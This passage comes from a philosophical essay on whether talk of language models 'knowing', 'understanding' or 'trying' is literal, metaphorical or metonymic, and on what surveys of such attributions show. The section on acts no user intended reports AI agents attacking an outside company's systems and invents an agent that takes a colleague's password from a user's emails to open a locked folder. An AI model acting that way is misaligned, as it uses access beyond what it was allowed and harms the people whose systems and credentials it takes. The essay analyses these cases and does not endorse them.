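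Some defenders of the literal reading make an exception for consciousness. A program trained on human descriptions of pain would probably produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything, so its training is a rival explanation for them. A critic could say the same about belief, since the training text is also full of people stating their beliefs. But belief and knowledge show themselves differently from pain. Someone who knows the way to the station can give directions from several starting points and correct a wrong map, and a program that does this has done more than produce the sentence "I know the way".

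This difference matches the distinction Grzankowski and colleagues draw between demanding and undemanding mental states. They count consciousness, moral agency and rational deliberation as demanding, because these seem to require a richly integrated mind. They think a much less demanding account of belief, desire and knowledge is possible. On an account they take from Fodor, a belief is an inner state that has a content, such as that it is raining, and plays the usual part in producing behaviour. They call the view that language models may have such states "modest inflationism".

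They don't claim that Fodor's account is right for human beings. If it leaves something out, a language model may have only "F-belief", a leaner state that meets Fodor's conditions. They insist that F-belief would still be a real mental state and not just a made-up definition. But "The model believes that Paris is in France" is literally true only if the model has what "believes" ordinarily refers to. If human belief involves more than F-belief, the sentence is true only in a special sense, much like the technical sense that Figdor rejects for flies.

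Grzankowski and colleagues also think that what people are willing to say should guide theories of belief. Botanists decided that kelp isn't a plant, but they still looked for a natural kind that covered most of the things people called plants. The comparison is fair, but it also allows that language models could turn out not to have beliefs, just as kelp turned out not to be a plant. People had been calling grass and oaks plants for centuries, whereas they have talked about the beliefs of language models for only a few years.

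Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge in a note that they know of nobody who has systematically explored what scientists mean when they ascribe mental states to language models. They follow Keeling and Street in reading such statements literally unless another reading is more plausible. This is a reasonable start, but it doesn't test the metonymic reading.

### From one answer to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They begin with what they regard as a plain observation, that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers that the capital is Paris.

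The rest follows from connections between mental capacities:

1. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers to a variety of questions on a topic knows things about that topic.
3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
4. Answering is a speech act, and so an action.
5. Anything that acts has intentions, and anything that has intentions has goals.
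6. Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to fit questions, can reason.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that if ChatGPT answers questions, it also has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals. They treat answering questions as strong evidence of these states but don't say that it *consists in* having them, so they don't see Block's machine as a problem for their argument. Similarly, if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the bare possibility that he is innocent doesn't make us less confident.

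Cappelen and Dever also deny that we need a theory of understanding before we can decide whether ChatGPT understands. Biologists could identify frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. To learn whether someone speaks Mandarin, we ask Mandarin speakers to talk to them for a while. Cappelen and Dever think people are right well over 99 per cent of the time about which things have minds, though ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, may have briefly fooled a few.

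People achieved that success rate when nearly everything that could hold a conversation was a person. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls recent chat assistants "anthropomimetic", because their designers made them so humanlike that users readily attribute minds to them. People's record with neighbours and refrigerators is therefore a poor guide to how often they are right about chat assistants, though they may still be right. Cappelen and Dever reply that we don't seem to detect minds by looking for human bodies, since we attribute mental states to very strange creatures in fiction. In fiction, however, the author decides which creatures have minds.

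Defenders of the literal reading offer several tests to show that people mean what they say about ChatGPT. If Ann says that her fridge is angry with her and somebody asks whether fridges can really be angry, she will admit that she only meant the ice machine is broken. If she says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London and somebody asks whether it really *told* her, she will say yes and describe the route. She can also say that Simon and ChatGPT both answered her question, which suggests that "answered" means the same for both. She can't say that ChatGPT "approximately" answered it, though she can say that dinner will be ready in approximately an hour.

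Cappelen and Dever direct these tests at loose talk and pretence, not at metonymy. A driver who says "I am parked out back" is speaking metonymically, yet he stands by the sentence when asked whether he is really parked there. So standing by a sentence is not evidence against a metonymic reading. Joining two subjects under one verb is a better test. "The van and I are both parked out back" sounds like a joke, but "Simon and ChatGPT both answered my question" doesn't. This is some evidence against a metonymic reading of "answered". The test gives weaker evidence about "knows", which sounded odd when applied to Ann and her calculator together.

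Most of Cappelen and Dever's opponents argue that ChatGPT lacks something that a thinker needs, such as a body, perception or a concern for truth. Cappelen and Dever call these exchanges the Game of Lacks. One of their two main replies is that the missing thing isn't necessary, because some people or animals lack it and still think. For example, they answer the claim that mutual understanding depends on a shared way of life by arguing that some people can't or won't live as most others do, and still think and speak.

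The other reply is that the supposedly missing thing is necessary but present. It may take an unfamiliar form. Defenders of literal attribution suggest, for example, that text typed by a user might be a language model's way of perceiving. They also argue from evidence that a system understands to the presence of whatever understanding requires. If a detective has good evidence that Smith shot Jones and someone objects that Smith has no gun, the detective may conclude that Smith has a gun after all. Likewise, if understanding requires intentions and ChatGPT understands, it must have intentions.

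The detective's reasoning is sound if her other evidence is strong and the objector has merely assumed that Smith has no gun. In ChatGPT's case, the other evidence is the conversation, and the dispute is about how much a conversation proves. Reversing the objection can't strengthen that evidence. Cappelen and Dever seem content to rely on it. They say they are almost as sure that ChatGPT understands questions as they are that most people do, and much less sure of any philosophical argument in their book.

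The connections between capacities also raise a difficulty about simpler machines. A pocket calculator reliably gives correct results for many multiplications. If that counts as answering questions, then by the steps above the calculator knows arithmetic, believes that 17 times 23 is 391, and has intentions and goals. This attributes far more to the calculator than Hauser did when he argued that his calculates and therefore thinks. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd can deny that the calculator answers anything, or can say that it answers without knowing. Cappelen and Dever consider a man called Adam who says that the chatbot Claude answers without knowing, and they find his position hard to take seriously. They ask why Claude keeps getting questions like the capital of Spain right if it doesn't know the answers.

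We can easily explain a calculator's right answers without mentioning knowledge. The connections between these capacities are familiar from human beings, who nearly always have them together, and Cappelen and Dever allow that the connections can fail. So before using them to credit ChatGPT with goals, we need some reason to think that its capacities also occur together.

### When the words change

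There are several positions between the whole-hog conclusion and a flat denial. Shevlin distinguishes three frameworks for AI mentality. On the "mindless machines" view, attributing mental states to language models is both false and inappropriate. On the "mere roleplay" view, it is false but can be appropriate, as when a reader attributes desires to a character in a novel. On the "minimal cognitive agents" view, language models may warrant limited attributions of states *like* belief and desire, which come in degrees and vary along several dimensions.

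Like the roleplay view, Boisseau's view holds that saying a machine knows something can be useful even though it isn't literally true, but metonymy involves no pretence. Shevlin objects that roleplay is unstable when designers build a system to make people take its mind seriously, and that a role normally requires someone to play it. Neither objection applies to a doctor who says "The software says it's harmless" and means that she relied on its score.

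Shevlin also separates "deep" concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, from "shallow" ones such as belief, which depend much less on it. If belief is shallow, discovering that a machine runs on silicon or predicts words won't show that it has no beliefs. But Block's machine is a reason to doubt that belief is shallow.

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a secondary sense of words, which is neither ordinary nor metaphorical. He asks whether the reader is inclined to say that Wednesday is fat and Tuesday lean, or the other way round. Someone who calls Wednesday fat doesn't give "fat" a new meaning and can't explain what Wednesday has in common with fat people, but no other word will do. Wittgenstein calls this sense secondary because only someone who already knows the primary sense can use a word in this way. He also says that people apply the concept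 of pain to inanimate things in a secondary way, as children do when they play with dolls.

Some talk about machines may use words in a secondary sense, as when someone calls Wednesday fat. A man who pities the old laptop he is about to throw away needn't expect anything of it. But drivers who say a satnav knows the way do rely on it, while no one relies on Wednesday's being fat. A secondary sense therefore fits talk about the laptop better than talk about the satnav.

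The standards for applying the word "understand" may vary with the purposes for which people use it. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, gives the example of explanation. People explain why a friend is angry, why an experiment gave a certain result, and how to solve a problem in calculus. They apply different standards each time, and no single set of standards defines the real concept of explanation. Stokhof uses the term "travelling concept" for a concept that stays recognizable while its standards change.

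He thinks that understanding can extend to machines too. It comes in degrees, and we judge it against a comparison class, so a pupil can understand calculus well for a sixteen-year-old but badly for an engineer. In his view, understanding is mainly an ability to act in the right way, with enough independence to respond to changing circumstances. His watch reminds him to stand up every hour, even when he is ill and ought to stay in bed, so it doesn't understand when he should stand. A pocket calculator similarly lacks understanding because it follows rules that people gave it and never departs from them in a way that others could recognize as a sensible innovation.

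Chatbots are a harder case, and Stokhof doesn't think "Do they understand?" has a simple answer. In people, understanding language is tied to doing things. If someone says Amsterdam is in the Netherlands but can't find either on a map, we wouldn't say he knows where Amsterdam is. Stokhof concludes that chatbots without bodies don't understand language as people do, and that insisting that they understand amounts to "forking the concept". He leaves open whether the two senses of the word would merge if machines could also move about and handle things. That would partly depend on whether people accept such machines as participants in important human practices.

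Turing's forecast that people would speak of machines thinking has partly come true, though they can still expect to be contradicted. Stokhof distinguishes changing a concept from changing our knowledge of what it applies to, which Turing did not do in his forecast. The difference matters a great deal to the literalist, as two older words show.

In 1850, many people doubted that a heavy machine could ever fly. Aeroplanes proved them wrong, because they had thought it impossible for such a machine to travel through the air under its own power. The word "computer", by contrast, has acquired a new meaning. In 1900 it usually meant a person who did calculations for a living. If someone said then that every computer needs to sleep, today's electronic computers don't refute him, because his claim was about people and is still true of them.

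People could start applying "understands" to chat assistants because the word's meaning changed or because they discovered something about understanding. If the word came to mean only "responds aptly to questions", Boisseau could accept the new use and still deny that chat assistants do what Ann does. She would have to give up that denial only if people had extended the word because they found out that Ann's understanding never consisted in anything the assistants lack.

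## Language models and AI agents as test cases

When Ann says that her calculator worked out a product, she clearly means the device. It is harder to tell what she means by "ChatGPT" when she says that ChatGPT knows the way to Heathrow, because several things help produce the answer.

A bare language model gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. It does nothing until another program gives it some text. In a chat system, that program picks one of these words or pieces, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. It then waits for the user. In an AI agent, the surrounding program can also treat some of the model's output as commands, such as database queries, carry them out, and add the results to the text that the model receives next, as Lin (2026) describes in *Six misconceptions about large language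 models*.

The user seems to be talking to a character. Shanahan describes a simple question-answering system in which hidden text precedes the user's question. The text introduces a conversation with BOT, "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent", and includes a few sample questions with BOT's answers. The model then continues the conversation much as it would continue the script of a play. If the hidden text had introduced a traveller who confuses countries, the same model might have wrongly placed Burundi north of Rwanda. We could then say that the traveller doesn't know where Burundi is, but we could hardly conclude that the model doesn't know. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) also describes chat systems in terms of role play, and finds little reason to take seriously what they say about their own consciousness.

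Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, similarly asks what "GPT-4" names: an abstract design, a copy running on a particular server, or the brief activity of that copy during a single chat. He sets the design aside because abstract things don't cause anything by themselves. He assumes we mean the running copy, but thinks there may be a case for the single chat. The choice affects which sentences are true. Suppose Ann mentions her nut allergy in one chat, and in another the assistant suggests a walnut cake. If "the assistant" means the single chat, the assistant in the second chat never knew about the allergy. If it means the whole product, and the product had stored a note about the allergy, it is more natural to say that the assistant forgot.

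Whether a system has goals also depends on the kind of system. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro denies that a model has any goals of its own after its initial training on text. Further training and instructions make a chat model's behaviour look goal-directed, and an AI agent with tools, memory and a planning loop comes closer to pursuing goals by itself.

The tool-and-user picture fits the chat system best. Ann uses the system to find her way to Heathrow, as she might use a map. She doesn't use BOT, just as a reader doesn't use Sherlock Holmes.

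### From the bare model to the robot

Shanahan wrote in his original paper that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Some readers took him to mean that ChatGPT is *just* a predictor and could never have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects this reading. He says he is concerned with how to use words, not with what these systems ultimately are. When he writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that talk of belief isn't always appropriate when a system produces a sentence, even if it would be when a person said the same thing.

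In Shanahan's view, the word "belief" applies most naturally to people and animals that find things out and then act differently. For example, someone asks whether a pot is full of water, and someone else looks in and reports back. A bare model is furthest from this case because it is completely passive. A chat system at least does something, and Shanahan is happy to say that ChatGPT "thinks" a colleague wrote a certain paper, but it can't go and look in the pot. Systems that also take in images come closer, followed by systems that can fetch web pages or run programs, and then by robots. At each stage, using the word requires less caution.

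Shanahan was less generous in the original paper, which discusses SayCan, a robot that can clear up a spilt drink. A language model rates how useful actions such as finding a sponge would be. A separate component uses the robot's sensors to rate how feasible each action is, and the robot attempts the one with the best combined rating. But the model learned language from text alone, not by talking to people while doing things with them, so he advised being just as cautious about this robot as about a system without a body.

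Shanahan's levels fit metaphor better than metonymy, since adding a camera makes a system more like someone who finds things out but doesn't change the system's connection with its users. Boisseau could accept this and still deny that the system ever literally believes anything.

AI agents that work only with software are also closer to Shanahan's scene than their lack of a body suggests. If Ann asks one whether a file is empty, it can open the file, find that it isn't, and change its plan, something the chat system couldn't do with the pot.

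### Imitation, simulation and speech

Boisseau's later work focuses on the text that machines produce. Both sides of the debate over whether machines understand appeal to imitation. In Turing's test, a good imitation of human conversation counts in the machine's favour. But Turing also mentioned oral examinations, which show whether a pupil understands a subject or only repeats it like a parrot.

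Polo Núñez (2026), in *¿Entienden los LLMs lo que producen?*, reports that Boisseau's article *Imitation and Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two meanings of "imitation". In the first, imitation is something a person does, as when a student chooses which of her professor's mannerisms to copy and adjusts her writing until it sounds right. In the second, an imitation is a product such as imitation leather, which does nothing itself but was made on the model of leather. Boisseau thinks language models produce text much as a factory produces imitation leather, and calls this "imitation manufacturing". On her view, a model that produces a convincing legal letter isn't imitating a lawyer, just as the factory isn't imitating a cow.

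In her December 2025 thesis, Boisseau reserves "imitation" for machine-produced texts and uses "simulation" when these texts form part of an apparent conversation, perhaps with a person. She concludes that machines don't speak, which means they don't assert, ask, order, advise or promise anything.

Suppose Ann tells her sister, "I'll bring the cake on Friday." Her remark meets all of Boisseau's conditions on speech. It has a point, since it saves her sister from baking. It follows a convention by which these words count as a promise. It expresses an aim of Ann's own, which Boisseau requires of most speech but not all. Ann knows that she is speaking and means something by it. The remark also commits her to bringing the cake, so her sister can complain if Ann doesn't.

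An assistant that writes "I'll remind you on Friday" fails some of these conditions more clearly than others. The sentence has a point for the user and conforms to the conventions of English, though an opponent will say that conforming to a convention isn't following it. Commitment is the hardest condition to meet. If the reminder never comes, Ann can complain to the company, but it is hard to see how she could hold the assistant to its word. Metonymy explains this case well. If the company authorized such messages, we can say that it promised the reminder through its software, as a railway announces a delay through a recorded voice.

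Gilestro regards "it is only imitating" as a common way of refusing evidence. He asks sceptics what a system would have to do to convince them that it wasn't just mimicking. Their answer must describe something researchers could measure, apply equally to people and animals, and be fixed before the results come in. One of his examples comes from insects, which scientists often dismissed as acting on reflex. Bumblebees learned from a demonstration to roll a ball to a target for a reward. When they were later tested without the demonstrator, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen moving, so they weren't just copying.

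Gilestro's charge has some force against anyone who uses "imitation manufacturing" as a reason to deny understanding. Imitation leather is an imitation because of how it was made, however good it is. If machine text is an imitation for the same reason, no improvement in the text could change that, but then we can't infer from its being an imitation whether the system understands anything. Polo Núñez accepts Boisseau's description and still credits language models with "superficial understanding". He requires that their text make sense in its context, that their internal states be partly organized by meaning, and that in some cases their words have a limited connection with things. He thinks they still lack, among other things, a stable orientation towards the truth.

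Boisseau's conditions on speech need a different defence. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, says openly that no behaviour could show that a machine undertakes commitments. Undertaking one means having a position among others who can challenge what one says and impose sanctions. He argues that in exchanges with language models, only the human judges what is correct and answers for the consequences. He takes the same view of experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a model's internal activity and check whether the model reports it. Models' ability to report these concepts is limited and unreliable, but he holds that self-reports wouldn't amount to commitments however capable the model.

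By Gilestro's test, this looks like a refusal of evidence, but some things do depend on a person's position. However well a clerk drafts deeds, she isn't a notary until somebody appoints her, and it isn't prejudice to say so. Promising also depends on position, and asserting may too. Knowing doesn't, since a rat can know where the stairs are without holding any position. Fenoglio's defence therefore supports Boisseau's claim that machines don't promise, but not the claim that they don't know. Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the necessary position, whereas Boisseau wants to abandon the idea of artificial speech entirely.

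### Language models as libraries

Even if machines don't speak, their sentences seem to mean something. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine an explanation they call bibliotechnism. It develops the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no thoughts of their own. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet in every printed copy of the book. If a page falls out and into a faulty photocopier, the word still refers to him on the copies, though nobody meant to make them. Its meaning there is derived from the biographer's use of the word.

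But language models often produce new sentences, which they can't have copied whole. Lederman and Mahowald answer with the example of a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it is intelligible. Its words and structure both come from human sentences. A program that picks words at random might also produce a sentence, but only by luck. Language models reliably produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that even the models' new sentences can inherit meaning from human authors.

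This is the metonymic view with authors in place of users. Boisseau holds that a calculator "knows" a product because of the person who uses it. A bibliotechnist holds that a model's text has meaning because of the people who wrote its training texts, and it would be natural to add that the model "knows" when Shakespeare was born because those people knew. Authors fit this role better than users in one respect, since some of them knew how to get to Heathrow, while Ann asks ChatGPT because she doesn't know.

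But knowledge is harder to inherit from authors than meaning. The sentence about Obama can take its words from one author and its structure from another, though neither ever asserted it. Similarly, an assistant may combine a train timetable with the check-in times for Ann's flight and tell her that she will miss it. If no author ever knew that she would miss it, "The assistant knew that she would miss her flight" can't be metonymy for what an author knew. The bibliotechnist's explanation of why the answer means something therefore doesn't explain how this attribution of knowledge could be true.

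New names are a problem for the view that a model's words get their reference from its training text. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably no author had used it for him before. They also propose asking a model to draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts. The training text couldn't have given those names their reference, because it was written before the picture existed.

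Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people who might supply the missing reference:

- The people who rated a model's answers during training may have connected its words with things. But Lederman and Mahowald suspect that models without this training could use new names nearly as well.
- The model's makers may have intended its words to have meaning, just as a thermometer's makers intend its readings to be temperatures, including ones that nobody has thought of. But then the same model would produce meaningful names if one team built it as a chatbot, and meaningless ones if another built it only to measure how probable sentences are.
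- The user may have meant "Marion Starlight" to refer to whoever fits the description. But a randomly generated prompt could happen to make the same request with no user behind it.
- Readers may give the name its meaning by understanding it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising suggestion, but readers can also make sense of a sentence drawn by the wind.

A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre, which would also explain its answers to further questions about Marion Starlight. Dennett holds that to have intentions is to behave in ways that intentions explain well. On that view, such cases are evidence that language models have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald add that this wouldn't make the models superintelligent, since rabbits and spiders have intentions too. They assume that models can use new names in this way and don't claim to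 have established how reliably models do so.

Researchers could test whether the model had settled on Robespierre. Some of the facts about Marion Starlight also fit Saint-Just and Couthon, two of his allies on the Committee who died with him. As Lin explains, a language model assigns probabilities to a range of possible continuations, and any reply is one sample from that range. Researchers could therefore return to the same point in the conversation many times and ask who Marion Starlight was. If the answer was always Robespierre, it would make sense to say that the model intended the name for him. If it was sometimes Saint-Just, the name probably didn't refer to anyone in particular until the model gave an answer, and the appeal to intention would explain much less.

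### Acts that no user intended

OpenAI and the research organization METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents OpenAI was testing had attacked an outside company's systems in July, though no user had asked them to. Such acts are harder for the metonymic view to explain than anything machines write. If "The agents tried to break in" is metonymy, some person must literally have tried to break in. "Caesar built a bridge" is true because his soldiers built it on his orders, but "Caesar looted a village" would be false if they had looted it against his orders.

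A smaller, invented case makes the possible replies easier to compare. Ann asks an AI agent to finish a report by noon. The agent needs figures from a colleague's locked folder. After failing twice to open the folder, it searches Ann's emails, finds the colleague's password and copies the figures. Ann says, "It tried to get round the lock." Ann didn't try to get round the lock herself, and she would have stopped the agent if she had been watching.

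Wanting a result doesn't mean trying every way of getting it, so a defender of metonymy can't explain the agent's attempt just by pointing out that its designers wanted it to finish tasks in spite of obstacles. If Ann trains her dog to fetch and it comes back with a neighbour's chicken, she may have to pay for the chicken, but she didn't try to take it. Who is responsible for an act is a separate question from who performed it. Lederman and Mahowald's objection about a model's makers also applies here, because two teams could build the same agent for different purposes and it would search the emails in either case.

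Appealing to a possible person, as the defender could with the calculator, doesn't help here either. The defender would say that anyone who did what Ann's agent did would be trying to get round the lock. Someone who could read the calculator's display is connected with the calculator by reading it, but this imaginary intruder is connected with the agent only by behaving like it, and an attribution based on likeness is a metaphor.

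Boisseau could accept that it is a metaphor and still deny that the agent literally tried anything. Fossa's *Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension* supports this account of how people talk. Fossa says that calling a self-driving car just a tool, like a hammer or a dishwasher, leaves something out. The car resembles living things in some ways, so people describe it with words meant for living things. But these words overstate the resemblance, so writers often put them in inverted commas. Fossa doesn't think the resemblance is accidental, because engineers design such systems to carry out functions without supervision and adapt to changes, as organisms do.

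If the attribution depends on likeness, Boisseau has to say how the agent differs from someone who really tries. Her idea of simulation doesn't answer this, because Ann's agent really copied the figures, whereas a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Saying that the agent was only playing a character doesn't answer it either, because an actor who opens a real safe while playing a burglar has still opened it. Boisseau could still say that the agent only simulated *trying*. Whether this is right depends on what trying requires.

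Trying may not require very much. A dog tries to open a gate if it pushes the gate, fails, and then paws at the latch. Water also flows round a stone, but once it settles in a hollow it doesn't take another route. If trying is taking steps towards a result and changing them when they fail, the agent literally tried to get the figures. To deny this, Boisseau would have to argue, as with the robot vacuum cleaner and the stairs, that trying requires needs or desires of one's own.

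Even on this undemanding reading, we have to be careful in saying what the agent tried to do. Frankish deliberately adopts the theory most favourable to language models, and still concludes that they have only a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action, presumably giving suitable replies. He illustrates the theory by asking ChatGPT where Balzac got married. It named Berdychiv in Ukraine, and when he asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it said no. Knowing that engineers designed ChatGPT to converse isn't enough to predict these answers, so Frankish treats it as having beliefs, as Dennett does with the chess computer.

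But Frankish also follows Dennett's rule that we shouldn't attribute more specific beliefs and desires than we need for prediction. By this rule, we shouldn't say that Ann's agent tried to use the folder *without permission* unless permission made some difference to what it did. If it would have searched for the password in the same way for Ann's own folder, we can say that it tried to get the figures, but not that it tried to get them without permission.

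A thorough literalist would attribute more to the agent. By Cappelen and Dever's reasoning, anything that acts has intentions and goals, so the agent intended to open the folder and had the goal of finishing the report. Lin warns against inferring agency from competence at a task. But Lin also says the loop of commands and results can work as a decision-making controller, even though each run of the model only predicts the next piece of text. A literalist can reply that no single neuron in Ann's brain decides anything either.

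The literalist will find it harder to say which thing had the intention. Suppose the agent works on the report in two sessions. The first finds the password and saves it in a note. The second, which has no record of where the password came from, reads the note and opens the folder. The system as a whole tried to get the figures, in the undemanding sense, because its steps led towards them and changed when a step failed. But no single session both looked for the password and used it. If two people did this, we could ask each what she knew and what she meant to do. Here only the model, Ann's instructions and the note last from one session to the next, and the model would have worked just as readily on a different task.

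## How people understand such attributions, and what the mistake costs

Ann was only one person talking about one machine when she said that her agent tried to get round the lock. To find out what people in general believe about such machines, psychologists have asked hundreds of participants at a time which mental states language models and robots have.

### What people say when researchers ask them

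In a study published in 2024, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents how far ChatGPT was capable of having subjective experience. About a third gave it the lowest rating, and the other 67 per cent credited it with at least some capacity for experience. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to rate it higher. Respondents who chose a rating just above the bottom of the scale may only have meant "I can't rule it out", so the result doesn't show that two-thirds of Americans think ChatGPT is conscious.

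In 2025, Colombatto and Fleming worked with the philosopher Jonathan Birch on an experiment that also covered reasoning and planning. Their 410 participants rated a language model's mental capacities and then made a series of decisions, which they could revise after seeing the model's advice. Those who rated its intelligence highly took its advice more often, while those who credited it with experience took it slightly less often, if anything. The experimenters didn't change anyone's beliefs, so people who already trusted the model may have rated it as more intelligent. But the result suggests that reliance on a machine has more to do with whether people think it knows and reasons than with whether they think it feels.

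Other experimenters have varied how a system is presented. Allison Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video that introduced language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. People who saw the companion video rated language models higher on capacities such as having intentions and remembering things, and a second study with 604 people found the same. Michelle Cohn and colleagues had 2,165 Americans use a simulated language model that answered in text alone or in text and speech, and that called itself either "I" or "the system". When it spoke, people found it more human-like and its information more accurate. The word "I" made its information seem more accurate and less risky in only one of the contexts they tested.

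Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb gives ChatGPT the role of an agent, which may encourage readers to think of it as an intentional speaker. They think grammar might strengthen this impression without being its real cause. The inconsistent effect of "I" reported above fits that claim, although it concerns a pronoun in the machine's own answers, not a verb that somebody else applies to it.

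### What a rating leaves out

None of these studies shows whether people meant their answers literally. Suppose a survey asks how strongly people agree that their satnav knows the way. Three drivers may all choose six out of seven, though one means it literally, another as a metaphor and the third as metonymy. A rating measures how strongly someone agrees with a sentence, and people can agree strongly with a figure of speech. For example, a man whose car is behind the building would presumably give "I am parked out back" the highest rating, though he means that his car is parked there.

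Low ratings are ambiguous too. Someone who often says her satnav knows the way may disagree with the same sentence in a questionnaire because the setting makes her take the words more strictly. Cultural background may also affect the answers. Freire and colleagues describe research in which participants judged mental, human and spiritual interpretations of scenes between people and robots. Among East Asian participants, animistic beliefs went with a greater readiness to attribute cognition to the robots, but not emotion. Among Western participants, it was the other way round.

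An older experiment comes closer to separating what people believe on reflection from how they talk. In 2008, Susan Fussell and colleagues gave people the transcript of a health interview conducted by a robot or a human, who was either polite or rude. When participants described the interviewer in their own words, or marked adjectives as true or false, they freely applied human traits to the robot. When asked afterwards whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings, they mostly said no. Much of what they had said about the robot therefore seems to have been loose or figurative. But the experiment was about temperament and emotion, and people might be less willing to take back the claim that a robot knows something than the claim that it is grumpy.

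No published study seems to ask people who have just said that a language model knows or understands something whether they meant it literally. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) states that the human metaphor for language models "is often taken literally", and points to people who have fallen in love with chatbots or come to believe that one is divine. These cases show that some users take the metaphor literally, but not how many.

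Researchers could offer participants several paraphrases, including one about the people who supplied the information, and ask which comes closest to what they meant. Asking only "Did you mean that literally?" might not be enough, since people also say "literally" for emphasis. Researchers could also test what participants infer, for example by asking whether they expect the satnav to cope with a closed road.

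### Measuring the words in papers and headlines

Researchers have also measured how often writers describe technology in human terms. In 2024, Myra Cheng and colleagues introduced AnthroScore, which uses a language model trained to fill gaps in sentences. They remove the name of a technology from a sentence and compare how likely the model thinks it is that a human or a non-human pronoun belongs there:

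AnthroScore = log [P(human pronoun) / P(non-human pronoun)]

Human pronouns are words such as "he" and "she", and "it" is a non-human pronoun. If the two kinds are equally likely, the score is zero. In "The system believes that the user is lying", a human pronoun would naturally replace "the system", so the score should be fairly high. "We installed the system on a laptop" should score low.

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to 15 years of research papers and to news stories about them. Scores in the papers rose steadily, papers about language models scored highest, and headlines scored higher than the papers they reported on. This is good evidence that the language changed, but it doesn't show that the writers' beliefs changed, because the score depends on the words around the gap, and those words can be the same in a metaphor as in a literal statement. A literalist can also suggest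 that researchers used more human verbs because the systems had begun to do more of what those verbs describe.

Metonymy is equally hard to count. AI Watch, a European Commission service, stated in a 2021 report that AI "has contributed to countering the current COVID-19 pandemic". The natural reading is that people used AI to help counter the pandemic. Readers are unlikely to be misled about who was fighting the disease, but a government couldn't learn from the sentence whose work to fund.

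### Who discovered the enzyme system

Credit often depends on who did what. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a "Claude-led discovery", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

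About 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a string of short, repeating pieces of DNA next to two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for a mystery protein. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic said its researchers only gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments, while the agents chose which leads to pursue. Nobody has yet established what this enzyme system does.

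Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group says it found the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement but hadn't published the finding. He had also used Claude for years and shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes, so he worries that later versions learned from his work.

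Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't trained on any user transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre accepts that he can't be sure his work played any part. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that it did, and adds that Anthropic acknowledged the enzyme was already known. Anthropic instead claimed that the pattern of repeats beside the enzyme was new.

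Anthropic reported that its AI had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own". But Anthropic's scientists had chosen the family of enzymes and supplied five examples. They didn't publish their exact prompts, so outsiders can't tell how far the instructions narrowed the search. If we say instead that Anthropic's scientists found the system with Claude's help, the dispute looks like an ordinary priority dispute between two laboratories. Calling Claude the discoverer draws attention away from the scientists at both.

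The rewritten sentence also leaves something out. Apparently none of Anthropic's scientists had noticed the repeats before an agent reported them, so "One of the agents spotted the repeats" can't be metonymy for something the scientists had spotted. The chess program's forced win is a similar case. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, argues that scientific instruments now carry out inferences that used to be part of scientists' reasoning. She thinks this blurs the boundary between instruments and agents, but doesn't take it to show that AI systems are agents in a strong sense. On this view, anyone describing the research should state which inferences the system made, whether or not "discovered" is the right word.

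Settling whether Claude can literally discover things wouldn't settle who deserves the credit. If a young researcher read Mestre's draft, forgot it, and later noticed the same repeats in a database, she would literally have noticed them, but most scientists would still want Mestre to get credit. If Claude had learned about the repeats from his drafts, he would have the same claim whether Claude reasoned or only matched patterns. Whether the information came from him is a factual question about training data, and the answer doesn't depend on what machines can do.

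### Who is the author

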